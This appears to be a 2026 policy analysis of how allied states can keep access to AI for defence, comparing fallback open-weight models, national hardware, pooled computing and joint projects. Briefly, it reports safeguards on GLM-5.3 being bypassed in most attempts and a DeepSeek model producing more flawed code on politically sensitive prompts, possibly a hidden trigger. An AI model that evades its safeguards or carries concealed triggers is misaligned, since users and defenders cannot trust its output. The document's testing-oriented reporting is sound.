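| Access guarantee | A sudden cut-off | Concessions to the producer state | The producer state may have a strong reason to break it |
| Models on national hardware | Remote shutdown, and a supplier reading the questions | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips and new versions still come from abroad |
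| Open-weight fallback | Loss of a closed model | Little beyond the hardware | It is months behind, and releases may stop |
| Pooled regional computing | Being too small to afford enough hardware | Billions, shared | A partner can be shut out |
| National frontier model | Dependence on foreign models | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus data centres | It falls behind and needs imported chips |
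| Joint project with the producer state | Exclusion from the frontier | A share of many billions | The producer state controls the site |
| Basic cyber defence | Most ordinary intrusions | Varies, but usually good value | It cannot replace lost command software |

Each of these measures deals with lost access, surveillance or hacking, but none would stop an ally from starting a war nearby or selling chips to a rival.

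### The cost of keeping up

The fifty top-ranked AI models all come from the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and 3.5 a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion.

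But any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Better methods halve the computing needed to reach it about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. A state with a smaller budget can therefore build what the leaders had some time ago. If R is the leaders' current training cost divided by the state's budget, g the yearly growth in the leaders' costs, and h the yearly fall in the cost of a fixed ability, the state is behind by

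L = ln R / ln(g·h) years

With g = 2.4 and h = 2.8, a state that can spend a tenth as much as the leaders is about 14 months behind. If its budget stays the same while theirs keeps growing, it falls another five or six months behind every year. These estimates are optimistic for the state, because the formula assumes that the state's engineers know everything the leaders knew at the time.

A state that trained its own model on a tenth of the leaders' budget would probably get a worse one than it could download for free. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks. The state might still want its own model, because it would know what went into it and nobody could stop the next version. Those reasons justify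 keeping a competent team and a modest model, but not racing to match the leaders.

### Kimi K3 as a fallback

TechInformed reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights under a custom licence. A week after the release, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers the two tests mentioned earlier: ExploitBench, which uses browser flaws, and the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

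| | GLM-5.2, the previous best open model | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete successes in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 or 7 |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76% as an average for unnamed top models. The samples are small, so one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

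An allied agency that lost its American model and switched to Kimi K3 would still have a useful tool for testing its own networks. It would find the first weaknesses along an attacker's route and often miss the later ones. It could partly make up for this by trying again. If the true success rate is 10%, the chance of at least one complete success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

UK AISI estimated that a similar run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so 20 attempts at that price would cost under $1,000. Repetition would help less with ExploitBench's hardest task, taking full control of the program, which Kimi K3 never managed.

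These tests measure only attack skills, and defenders spend much of their time on other work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are urgent do not need a frontier model. Translation and staff paperwork probably don't either. For these tasks, an open-weight fallback may be as good as anything the state could build itself. In the earlier break-even example, that would make borrowing worthwhile at any risk of a cut-off.

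The state must be able to access its fallback model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. At around $30,000 each, 64 chips cost about $2 million, which any defence ministry can afford, though one such cluster would not serve a whole government. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping a copy of the weights on national machines and regularly practising the switch to them. The local copy is needed because a download site or hosting company can close too. A ministry that has stored the weights but never run them would have to find and fix any problems during a crisis.

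### Newer open models

Kimi K3 lost its lead within weeks. In August, Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own tests that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

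Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, UK AISI reported on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network.

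The American order of June 2026 cut off allies' access to two models, including Mythos 5. Five months later, allied defenders could download a rough equivalent of Mythos 5 that no government can recall. The fallback is therefore much better than one would expect from July's figures.

UK AISI thinks, however, that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, because closed models improved too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. How much a six-month gap matters depends on the opponent. Criminals mostly use open models or rented commercial ones, so a defender with the best open model is roughly level with many of them. A defender facing the intelligence service of a producer state may face a model that hasn't been released.

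Better open models also make attackers more dangerous. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. The researchers published their findings with Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, but US government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

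### Chinese models on allied networks

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models would only replace one European dependency with another. But the risks differ from those of a hosted service, because a model's weights are a file of numbers that, on a closed network, can't send anything to China or be controlled remotely from there.

A model can still behave in ways that its user does not know about. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time in ordinary tests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training rather than sabotage. A deliberate trigger would be harder to find, because testers would have to guess the words that set it off.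 The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China similarly said in a November report that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

The committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The break-ins are good evidence that open models help criminals, but refusing to run DeepSeek on its own systems would not have made a Korean bank safer.

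The other weakness of Chinese open-weight models as a fallback is that Beijing or Washington could restrict their supply. The committees found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had not imposed a general ban by mid-October but was using procurement bans. American forces may also refuse to connect to an ally's air-defence software if it includes a Chinese model.

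A sensible compromise is to use Chinese model weights for testing networks and for work that people check, but to keep them out of command and targeting. European governments can also build on Mistral's models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national model projects built wholly or partly on them, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland.

### What a guarantee could contain

Woodward and Rogoyski want producer states to publish the grounds on which they would restrict a model, consult allies before restricting it, exempt allied defenders and offer remedies. Such terms would have helped in June. The order lasted 18 days, so with even three weeks' notice it would have ended before any allied user lost access.

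But a government that fears an imminent disaster will not agree to wait three weeks. An exemption for named agencies is more realistic. The Commerce Department improvised one for American organisations within a fortnight, and it could have prepared a list of allied organisations in advance.

Existing promises about military supplies are fairly weak. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with around twenty partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, under which each side tries to prioritise the other's urgent defence orders, but these are not legally binding. An AI guarantee would probably be similar, and allies would have to make concessions to get it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to chips.

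Woodward and Rogoyski also advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight model. This suits a civilian business such as a supermarket, but the only two producer states are the United States and China, so a NATO army with a supplier from each would be sending queries to a Chinese company. Two American suppliers are a better choice for most allies. They would have been enough in June, when the order named only Anthropic, but they would not help if Washington restricted every American company at once.

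A stronger arrangement is to install a closed American model on the ally's own machines, as the Pentagon did with Claude. NATO moved in this direction in November 2025, when its communications agency bought a Google cloud system, cut off from the public internet, for the alliance's training and analysis centre in Poland. The supplier can't switch off such a system remotely. But the model's weights have to leave the United States, so the US government can block any new version.

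### Galileo

European governments built Galileo as an alternative to GPS because Washington could degrade or deny GPS service. In December 2001 the Pentagon's second-ranking official, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with GPS's military signals. A 2004 agreement settled the dispute by moving some Galileo signals and making the two systems' civilian signals compatible.

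Galileo was late and expensive. The private companies that were meant to share the cost pulled out in 2007, and the EU paid for the rest. The first services began in December 2016, and by 2020 Europe had spent roughly €10 billion. Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of these alternatives to GPS at tens of billions of dollars. They see this as a warning to producer states that even close allies will pay for a duplicate if they can't be sure of the original.

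The comparison with Galileo is politically encouraging, but it is misleading about the technology. A navigation satellite works for more than ten years, and finding a position takes the same calculation in 2026 as in 1996. Europe could therefore arrive two decades late and still have something as good as GPS, whereas a frontier model that arrived two years late would be obsolete. Europe also built most of Galileo itself, but a European AI programme has to buy American-designed chips. €10 billion over two decades would pay for about a quarter of a one-gigawatt data centre.

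Phones use GPS and Galileo together, so most owners didn't notice when Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019. Replacing a language model inside targeting software takes much more work than switching between satellite systems.

Galileo also shows how pooling can go wrong. Britain helped pay for the system but lost access to its encrypted government signal and security-related contracts when it left the EU. Britain then committed £92 million to planning its own system, which might have cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and gave up in 2020. A state that joins a regional computing pool should agree with the other members on what happens if it leaves, or if they disapprove of a war it is fighting.

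### What governments have bought

The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and includes four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000. The gigafactories would use imported chips, and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

Britain has been more modest. It committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (a measure of calculating speed) within a year. A £500 million fund backs British AI companies, and a group of them is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain is right to invest in hardware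 to run models, skilled people and the ability to test what others build. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 assessment supports their view, since few governments could have assessed that model themselves.

South Korea is trying to build its own general-purpose models. In August 2025 it chose five teams to compete for government support, with regular eliminations. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because its entry relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The government applied a strict standard of independence, and the result shows how hard independence is to achieve, even for a leading maker of memory chips.

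Canada announced up to C$2 billion for domestic computing in December 2024. It also gave the Canadian developer Cohere up to C$240 million for computing in a data centre that the American company CoreWeave would run. Japan is paying for selected domestic models and computers as a fallback while staying in global supply chains. India supports Sarvam, whose models work in Indian languages and serve schools and clinics. This year India also got a supercomputer that uses American chips and was funded with Emirati money.

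The Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found foreign partners in about 70% of the national projects it tracked, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Building a data centre on national soil therefore often shifts the dependence from the cloud company to the chip supplier. Such a project still has some value, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, but calling it independent is an exaggeration.

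Military uses lag behind civilian ones. ICDS argues that European allies must be able to use advanced models in defence without the United States, and finds their adoption of military AI uneven. Most of the programmes above focus on growth, language and public services. Few governments have explained which of the new machines their forces could use in a war, or which other users would have to give them up.

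### A joint project and its votes

Allies could instead ask the United States to train frontier models with them. Belfield's 2024 paper on governing AI proposes doing this through a public-private partnership, and argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or country. Joint training would also give allies knowledge of the models that no purchase contract provides.

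The difficulty is how to divide the votes. Suppose that the United States pays 60% of the cost and four allies pay 10% each. If votes are proportional to payments and a simple majority decides, the United States decides everything. With a two-thirds rule, it needs only one ally and can choose whichever is easiest to persuade. If each country has one vote, three allies that together paid 30% can overrule the country that paid 60%, so the United States would not sign. Requiring unanimity protects every member from being outvoted, but also lets any member block a decision in an emergency.

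Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, limited the power of its largest member. The American member began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped any one member at 40% of the votes. The United States accepted this partly because satellites were useless without ground stations in other countries.

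If a shared AI project's data centre is in Texas, a court there and the US Commerce Department have more power over it than any voting rule gives the allies. Allies would do better to ask for copies of the final model weights, stored on their own soil, and to accept fewer votes in return. The United States would reasonably worry about theft from each additional site, so it might offer copies to Britain and Japan long before it offered them to smaller partners.

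No such project exists, but Washington does offer a programme to export American AI technology and infrastructure. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises an argument that the programme's success will depend on meeting other countries' demand for sovereignty as those countries define it.

### Duplication and interoperability

The main objection to national systems is that they waste money and make it harder for allies to fight together. If the 31 NATO members other than the United States each spent $100 million on hardware for running models, the total would be $3.1 billion, about the price of one 100,000-chip cluster. Many would have bought nearly the same thing, and some would struggle to find people to run it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom of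 choice by cooperating.

Interoperability is a weaker objection to allies running different models, because their systems can still exchange maps, orders and target data in a common format. Different models also provide an independent check on a doubtful target. The danger comes from national projects that invent their own data formats or start too late to be tested with NATO's Maven system before a war.

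Allies can share model testing, data formats and most staff training without giving up much control. But each ally should be able to run models on its own in a crisis, at least if it might one day fight without its partners' approval. Poland needs this ability, while Luxembourg can probably rely on its neighbours for it.

### Basic security

Woodward and Rogoyski think that a pound spent on the basic security of critical systems almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model. AI-assisted attacks so far support this view, since they have mostly used old weaknesses. Better models may even strengthen the argument, because someone has to repair each flaw they help find and install the repair. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A hospital with two overworked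 technicians gains little from learning about more flaws if it can't keep up with the repairs.

This work needs no permission from an ally, and it helps protect against criminals, rivals and the ally's own spies. It won't provide commanders with target lists if their command software stops working. A small state with little money should probably start with repairs and a stored open-weight model that its staff practise using, and add larger hardware only when it has people to run it.
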